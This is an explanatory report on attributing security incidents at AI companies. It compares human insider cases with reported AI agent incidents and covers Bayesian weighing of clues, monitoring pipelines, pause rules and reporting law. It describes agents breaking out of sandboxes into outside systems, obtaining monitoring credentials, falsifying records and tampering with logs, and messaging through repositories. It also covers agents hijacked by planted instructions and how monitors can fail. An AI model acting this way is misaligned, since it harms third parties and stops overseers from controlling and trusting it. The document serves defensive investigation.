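| Sharp, Ubiquiti | Administrator of cloud and code accounts | A breach, then a ransom note | Outside hacker | Under three months from discovery | Exposed home address, VPN payment |
| Ding, Google | Engineer with access to chip and data center documents | Uploads from China | Employee saving a record of his work | 19 months from first upload, under a month from first questions | Upload logs, after the Beijing event prompted a search |
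| Intern, ByteDance | Shared training cluster | Failed training jobs | Bugs | About two months, by an anonymous account | Not public |
| Schulte, CIA | Developer who had lost administrator rights | Publication by WikiLeaks | An insider | 321 days to discovery, then about a week to a suspect | Match with one backup, recovered logs |
| False employee, KnowBe4 | New engineer with limited access | Alert on a new laptop | Accidental infection | 25 minutes to isolate the laptop, longer to identify the operative | Failure to take a call, then outside investigation |
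| Sony Pictures | None | Threatening image on screens | North Korea or a former employee | 25 days for the FBI, almost four years for detailed public evidence | Linked accounts and exposed addresses |
| Engineer, OpenAI | Employee without permission to use the room | Hidden recorder | Unresolved | Arrest after nine days, no verdict | Camera footage, chatbot records and a second recorder, all untested in court |

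The long delays had two reasons. Google and the CIA lost most of their time before they knew that anything was missing, then found a suspect quickly. Better monitoring would have helped them most. Ubiquiti and ByteDance knew that something was wrong but first assumed the wrong kind of cause, and they needed someone to question the obvious explanation.

In the solved cases, the best evidence usually came from records the suspect couldn't control. Sharp could reduce how long Ubiquiti's logs were kept, but he couldn't edit the records of a home internet connection or a payment. Copying the logs immediately to a system Sharp didn't administer would have helped Ubiquiti more than hash-chaining them, because hash chains can't restore deleted entries.

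Several suspects also made mistakes in hiding. Sharp's VPN failed to reconnect, the Sony attackers exposed their IP addresses, and Ding appeared on a public stage under his own name. These mistakes helped investigators only because someone had recorded or noticed them. KnowBe4 depended less on luck because it restricted what new employees could access, and its staff asked for a conversation that the impostor couldn't safely have.

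Shared administrator accounts gave more people the means to steal Ubiquiti's code, and later made it harder to prove who had. Sharp copied the code through a high-level company GitHub account, so the account name couldn't identify the person using it. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its agents' shared login.

Putting a suspect on the response team is a worse mistake, because a culprit can then watch the investigation and try to misdirect it. Sharp is one example, and Peter Williams, general manager of a US defense contractor, is another. Court documents describe how the contractor had put Williams in charge of its own inquiry into a leak. In 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months for selling parts of hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The people who know a system best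 are often the natural choice to investigate an incident, but they are often natural suspects too. A company can't exclude them all, but it can have someone outside the team hold the evidence and check the main findings.

### Which lessons apply to agents

The need for independent records and the advice to keep suspects away from the investigation also apply to agents. An agent that can read a company's chat channels could learn what responders plan to check, much as the intern at ByteDance allegedly did by attending meetings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Using a suspect model to read its own transcripts, as Greenblatt and the METR staff did, raises a similar problem.

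A developer can also give each new model version little access at first, much as KnowBe4 limits new employees, and extend it as evidence accumulates. The operative at KnowBe4 misbehaved on the first evening, but an agent may complete thousands of ordinary tasks without trouble and break the rules only when it meets an impossible one. A clean trial period is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave, unless the trial includes impossible tasks.

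The method that dated the CIA leak could help if someone stole a model. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and each copy differs slightly from the last. If a stolen model exactly matched one of these copies, the suspects would be limited to the people, jobs and agents that could read that file after it was saved.

Much of the other evidence in these cases has no equivalent for an AI agent. Sharp had a PayPal account, Ding had investors to impress, and both told investigators lies that could be checked. Outside the company's systems, an agent has only the accounts it has created or taken over on other services. Those accounts are worth finding, as the staging account in the Hugging Face case was, but they won't reveal a job interview or a second employer.

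Agents also give dishonest employees something new to blame. Sharp had to invent a hacker, write a ransom note and maintain the lie. After the incidents of 2026, an employee at an AI company could blame a training job, and many colleagues would find that believable. Investigators who conclude that an agent took data should also check who wrote its task, who changed its permissions, and who could retrieve the data it sent.

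### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These cases are public because somebody discovered them and then either went to court or chose to talk, so careless offenders are probably overrepresented. Suppose there are 100 careful insiders and 100 careless ones, and their employers catch 10 of the careful and 80 of the careless. Careless people would then account for 89 percent of the known cases but only half of all insiders in the example. A security team that studied the known cases would come to expect mistakes, and might treat their absence as a sign of innocence.

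Crimes that are easy to notice are also overrepresented among known cases. A Justice Department indictment accuses former employees of a government contractor of deleting databases after they were fired. A company quickly notices missing databases, but it can overlook copying because the original file remains. The CIA's task force wrote that if a foreign government had received the agency's stolen tools and kept quiet about them, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

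The times in the table are probably shorter than is typical for insider cases, because the table leaves out unsolved ones. Companies that detect a theft may also prefer to fire the insider quietly rather than go through a trial that would reveal more of their secrets and embarrass them in front of customers. KnowBe4 had an unusual incentive to publish, since its business is teaching others to avoid such tricks and it had stopped this one early.

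Innocent people who came under suspicion are the hardest to count. A false accusation that ends in a quiet dismissal produces no court record, and the employer may still believe it found the culprit. TechCrunch reported that a developer at Williams's company lost their job over a suspected leak and denied involvement. The developer might have had no way to challenge that suspicion if investigators had not later caught Williams.

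## Weighing the evidence and acting before the answer is certain

The dispute over Sony was largely about how much weight to give clues that fit more than one explanation. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, makes those weights explicit, so investigators can see why they disagree.

### Combining three clues

Suppose a firewall raises a series of alerts about one training server. Based on past alerts, the security team estimates a 70 percent chance that the cause is an ordinary fault, 15 percent that it is the team's own agent, 10 percent that it is an outside attacker and 5 percent that it is an insider. The team then learns that the alerts occur only while agents' code is running, that they continue after staff change their passwords, and that they match tool calls in an agent's transcript.

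For each clue, the team estimates a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the clue if a given explanation is true. An agent's traffic would nearly always occur while its own code is running, so the timing clue has a likelihood of 0.9 if the agent is responsible. Some faults also appear only when code runs, such as a program that makes an unwanted connection every time it starts, so the likelihood is 0.3 for a fault. A person could act at any hour, so the likelihood is 0.1 for a person.

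Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form, which compares two explanations at a time:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood under one explanation / likelihood under the other)

The odds that the cause is an agent rather than a fault start at 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21. The timing clue is three times as likely with an agent as with a fault, which raises the odds to 0.64. The password clue is equally likely with either, so it doesn't change the odds. The transcript clue is 45 times as likely with an agent, which raises the odds to about 29 to 1.

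To compare all four explanations at once, the team multiplies each starting probability by its three likelihoods, then divides each product by the sum of the products:

| Explanation | Starting probability | Only while agents' code runs | Continue after password change | Match tool calls | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.00378 | 3.3% |
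| Own agent | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10935 | 96.5% |
| Outside attacker | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00010 | 0.09% |
| Insider | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00008 | 0.07% |

Before the team reads the transcript, a fault is still the most likely explanation, at 60 percent against 39 percent for an agent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the transcript match and is only as reliable as that match.

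The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the team had thought an agent very unlikely, as most people did before July 2026, and had given it 1 percent and an outside attacker 24 percent. The same three clues would then have raised the agent's probability to only 64 percent. If the team had given it zero, no evidence could have raised it, because zero times anything is zero. Hugging Face in effect gave zero to a runaway test at an AI company when its first disclosure left that possibility off the list.

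These numbers are all judgments, and a different team might choose others. Writing the likelihoods down before checking each clue helps, because once people know the result, they tend to adjust the numbers to suit the explanation they already prefer.

### How the 96 percent can shrink

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation, and here they may not be. Suppose a faulty program in the sandbox contacts an outside address every time an agent builds some code. The traffic will then occur only while agents' code is running and always just after a tool call, so both clues follow from the same fact. If a fault that passes the timing test has a 30 percent chance of also matching the transcript, instead of 2 percent, and a person has a 50 percent chance, the probability that an agent was responsible falls to 65 percent.

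The transcript may also be unreliable, for example if it lacks exact times, as OpenAI's did. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the transcript's times are wrong, and that a transcript with wrong times would appear to match half the time whatever the cause. The probability of a match becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.116, if a fault was the cause, and 0.82 if an agent was. The probability that an agent was the cause is then 82 percent.

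An insider who could edit the transcript could add tool calls to frame the agent. Raising the probability of seeing that clue if an insider was responsible from 0.05 to 0.9 increases the probability of an insider from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 85. That is still low, but high enough for the team to check who had permission to edit the file.

Finally, the team left out the possibility that the agent was hijacked, meaning that it was following planted instructions. Suppose the team now gives this explanation a third of the agent's starting 15 percent. A hijacked agent runs code, ignores password changes and leaves tool calls in its transcript like any other agent, so all three clues are equally likely whether or not the agent was hijacked. The 96.5 percent therefore splits two to one against hijacking, just as the starting 15 percent did, and more evidence of this kind won't change that ratio.

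| Assumption | Own agent, not hijacked | Hijacked agent | Fault | Outside attacker or insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 96.5% | Not considered | 3% | 0.2% |
| Timing and transcript clues overlap | 65% | Not considered | 34% | 1% |
| Transcript may be unreliable | 82% | Not considered | 18% | 0.4% |
| Hijacked agent added | 64% | 32% | 3% | 0.2% |
| All three changes | 40% | 20% | 39% | 1% |

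With all three changes, the team can no longer tell whether its agent misbehaved or its software was broken. Each change is modest and realistic, so a single figure such as 96.5 percent is less trustworthy than the range found by varying the assumptions.

Replaying the episode without the suspect text would help show whether that text hijacked the agent or the agent misbehaved on its own. If the agent doesn't make the uploads in the replay, and that result is 16 times as likely for a hijacked agent as for one acting on its own, odds of 2 to 1 against hijacking become 8 to 1 in favor. The agent's own reasoning might also help, but less reliably.

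### Looking for evidence against each explanation

Many investigators will not want to put numbers on their hunches. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, offered a method that doesn't require numbers. He noticed that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence that fits it, even though the same evidence may fit other explanations equally well.

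In Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, the team lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side. It then works along each row, checking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation has no diagnostic value, meaning that it doesn't help the team choose between them. The team tries to eliminate explanations and keeps the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence in its favor.

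In the example, an investigator could suspect the agent and truthfully report three clues that fit. But by working along the rows, the investigator would see that the password clue fits a fault just as well. Heuer also wanted analysts to look for evidence that should exist if an explanation were true. For example, if a faulty program is responsible, a replay without the model should produce the same traffic.

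Heuer's last steps are to check which few items of evidence the conclusion depends on, report how likely the rejected explanations still are, and name future events that would change the conclusion. For this team, one such event would be another alert from the server after every agent and leftover program on it had stopped.

The method is popular, but there is little evidence that it improves judgment. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested it in 2019 on 50 intelligence analysts, only some of whom used it. Those trained in it didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. One possible reason is that a table of "consistent" and "inconsistent" gives weak and strong evidence the same weight. A clue that is 45 times as likely under one explanation as under another should count for much more than one that is three times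 as likely. Still, listing every explanation first takes almost no effort, and in the example it would have put the hijacked agent on the list.

### False clues in the Olympic Destroyer attack

Bayes' rule and Heuer's method can both fail if someone has planted the evidence. On February 9, 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware disabled computers belonging to the organizers. Wi-Fi failed at the stadium, and visitors couldn't print tickets from the official website. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

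Within days, security companies had found resemblances to the work of three countries. Some of the code looked like tools that researchers had linked to Chinese groups. The malware spread in a way similar to earlier attacks attributed to Russia. Other features pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and North Korea was an easy suspect for an attack on South Korea.

The strongest-looking clue was a Rich header, a hidden record in one of the malware's files. Microsoft's software for building programs adds this record to list the tools that made the file. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a program that Lazarus had used. Few investigators or attackers pay attention to this header, so the match seemed like a mistake that only Lazarus could have made.

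Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the header listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, although the rest of the file contained traces of a much newer one. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service with this and other attacks, and accused them of imitating Lazarus's code.

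Attackers have more reason to forge a clue that experts value, and the possibility of forgery can make a strong clue fairly weak. Suppose Lazarus's own program would have this header 90 percent of the time, and another attacker's would have it by accident one time in 10,000. A match then favors Lazarus by 9,000 to 1. If one in 20 other capable attackers would copy the header on purpose, the ratio drops to about 18 to 1.

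Investigators at AI companies should expect similar tricks, since an AI agent is now a believable culprit. A person can easily imitate comments in throwaway code, a model's name and machine-like timing, and an insider can easily plant a command in a task's setup files. Kaspersky's approach of checking whether the parts of the evidence agree with each other would help here too, because a forger who copies one feature may neglect the rest. For example, if an agent issued the commands in a log, the model's servers should have a record of generating them.

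### How much certainty a decision needs

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, not a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Tactical work establishes how the intrusion happened. Operational work reconstructs the whole operation and determines what kind of attacker could have run it. Strategic work deals with who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Their model also covers communicating the findings, since a conclusion that nobody trusts or understands is of little use.

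An investigator can be confident on one level and nearly ignorant on another. On July 16, Hugging Face knew a good deal about how the intrusion had worked but not who was responsible, and it could still close the intruder's routes in. Rid and Buchanan, writing about governments, argue that the strategic answer depends partly on what is at stake politically. How certain a company needs to be also depends on the decision it is making.

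Suppose pausing a training run for a day costs $200,000, and letting it continue for that day would cause $20 million of damage if an agent or a person is behind the alerts. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of such a cause exceeds 1 percent. In the example, that probability was 30 percent before the team had any clues, so the team should have paused the run before weighing them.

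Accusing an employee requires a far higher probability of guilt. If the company considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty person that day, it should wait until the probability exceeds 95 percent. The probability of the insider explanation never rose above 5 percent. Each action has its own threshold, so there is no single point at which the team knows enough to act.

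### Steps that are right whoever is responsible

Some steps make sense under all of the explanations, and responders can take them while the investigation continues.

They should first preserve evidence, because the other steps can destroy it. They should freeze the sandboxes, copy the logs, and save the task, the image, the model version and the settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside researchers would need, among other things, complete transcripts, working copies of the models and access to the training data after a serious incident. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a company that keeps only what it needs for its own first answer may make a later check impossible.

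Next, responders should pause the run and revoke the credentials it could have used. A pause stops a misbehaving agent, interrupts an insider's job, takes the sandboxes away from an intruder, and gives engineers time to repair a fault. Responders have to revoke tokens and signing keys as well as passwords. In the example, the alerts continued after a password change, as would be expected if the sender used a token or needed no login.

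Besides losing time, a pause may alert an outside attacker, who may then begin deleting traces. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn what else the intruder controls. Waiting like this is harder to justify in a training run, where the suspect may be one of thousands of agents and each hour of training may reinforce the behavior.

OpenAI took several steps of this kind on July 20, while it was still working out what its agents had done. Responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. At first, they also denied the sandboxes all outbound network access. Each of these measures would have been just as sensible against a human intruder who had taken over the same server.

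Responders should also warn third parties whose credentials turn up in the evidence. OpenAI's request that Hugging Face replace its credentials would have been right no matter who had stolen them.

Waiting for a complete explanation can leave other organizations unaware for months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patient records.

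### Steps that depend on the cause

If an agent or an intruder used Dana's account, Dana is probably the best available witness and should hear about it quickly. But if Dana is the culprit, a warning gives Dana time to delete files and prepare a story. Once the logs are safe, a reasonable compromise is to ask a neutral question, such as whether Dana launched job 77. This reveals little to a culprit and doesn't make an innocent person feel accused.

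A company can call the police without naming a culprit, as Hugging Face did in July. It had evidence of a break-in and was right to report it, even though the cause turned out to be another company's test. A company should be much surer before it names an employee or a foreign group. If it believes its own agent broke into someone else's system, it should contact the victim at once, and its lawyers will need to consider what it may have to tell the authorities about its own conduct.

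Withdrawing a model makes sense only if its behavior was an important part of the cause. OpenAI had good grounds for doing so in July, but the withdrawal took longer to carry out than to decide on. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. On July 29, they found and stopped another, little-used version. OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from the main one, a sensible precaution because a derived model may behave the same way.

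Deciding what to do with a hijacked agent is harder. Withdrawing the model may be excessive if any model would have followed the planted text, but returning it to service unchanged leaves it open to the same attack. During the replays, the company can keep the model running on tasks that involve no outside content.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since made pausing the default for its most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how this works:

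1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.
2. Those investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorized access or data theft.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
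4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof. In June, the on-call staff let a run continue after tracing a port sweep to it. Under the new rule, responders can't let a run continue just because they know which agents caused an alert. To continue, they have to show that the alert was wrong. They can pause the run before they know who or what was responsible.

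But the June mistake could still happen again under this rule. If an agent taking a hacking test scans a network, one responder might call the alert false because scanning is part of the test, while another might call it real because the agent scanned the wrong network. OpenAI would need to define a false positive by whether the agent crossed a boundary, not by whether anyone is surprised. The deadline could also encourage tired responders to dismiss an alert at minute 29 to avoid stopping an expensive run.

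OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes monitoring with four automated layers of review followed by a human response. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all use with tools for Astra, a more capable model.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test favors the monitors because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve them at catching that kind of behavior, and the next incident may look different.

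OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much training time mistaken pauses will waste.

A company can save a lot of training time by giving responders better evidence, even if the number of false alarms stays the same. Suppose one run produces ten false top-level alerts a week, and responders clear eight of them in time. The other two each stop the run for four hours, so it loses eight of the week's 168 hours, or about 5 percent. If responders could clear only five in time, the run would lose 20 hours, or 12 percent. A record that immediately connects an alert to an episode might let responders settle in ten minutes what would otherwise take a day.

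Results from an earlier OpenAI monitoring system suggest that top-level alerts may be rare in ordinary work. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions with internal coding agents in five months. None triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. However, coding assistance is much tamer than a hacking evaluation, and the earlier system used different rules.

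An incident on September 20 tested the new arrangements. According to TechSpot, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

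Detection had worked well, and there is no sign that anyone was confused about the cause. The delay came from relying on a pause that hadn't happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who use a version of the system, warns that a registered block does not confirm that the agent has stopped or that its earlier actions have been undone. Responders should therefore check a separate source, such as the firewall, to confirm that the activity has ended. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced a tool called Control Room for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

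After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its repairs. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also held back a larger run until August 28. These pauses were far more disruptive than a mistaken four-hour stop would be, which is an argument for tolerating a fair number of false alarms.

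### What a company has to report

The cause also affects which laws apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

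- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
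- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

An insider who quietly copies a model would therefore not trigger this duty unless someone was hurt as a result, but an agent that deceives its developer might trigger it even if no one was hurt. An ordinary fault would rarely qualify. If the 3 a.m. upload contained model weights, whether it had to be reported could depend on who sent it and why.

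Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified is debatable. It caused no known injuries, so the fourth category is the most relevant. OpenAI's agents falsified records and tampered with logs. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception of the developer. But OpenAI concluded that the agents were targeting the automated grader and found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Someone would also have to decide whether the behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

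The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to an outcome such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories two days to make a first report of disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights.

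The code's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. The code limits this advantage by also covering cases in which the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, though it doesn't give a percentage. In the invented example, even the most pessimistic assumptions left a 60 percent chance that an agent was responsible, hijacked or not, and a company would struggle to argue that this was too low. The code also expects later reports, so the company can state its uncertainty in the first report and correct the cause in a later one.

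Some duties apply whatever caused the incident. Under the EU's data protection law, an organization has 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This deadline applies even if the organization doesn't yet know whether an employee or an agent was responsible. Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy from September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

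European regulators may soon test how far these duties extend. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

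Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such testing because of its exemption for research. The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a sandbox, so it is unclear whether that exclusion applies. It may also matter which model acted, since the attack involved both an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already public. If the exemption protects only the unreleased model, the Commission will have to establish which actions came from Sol.
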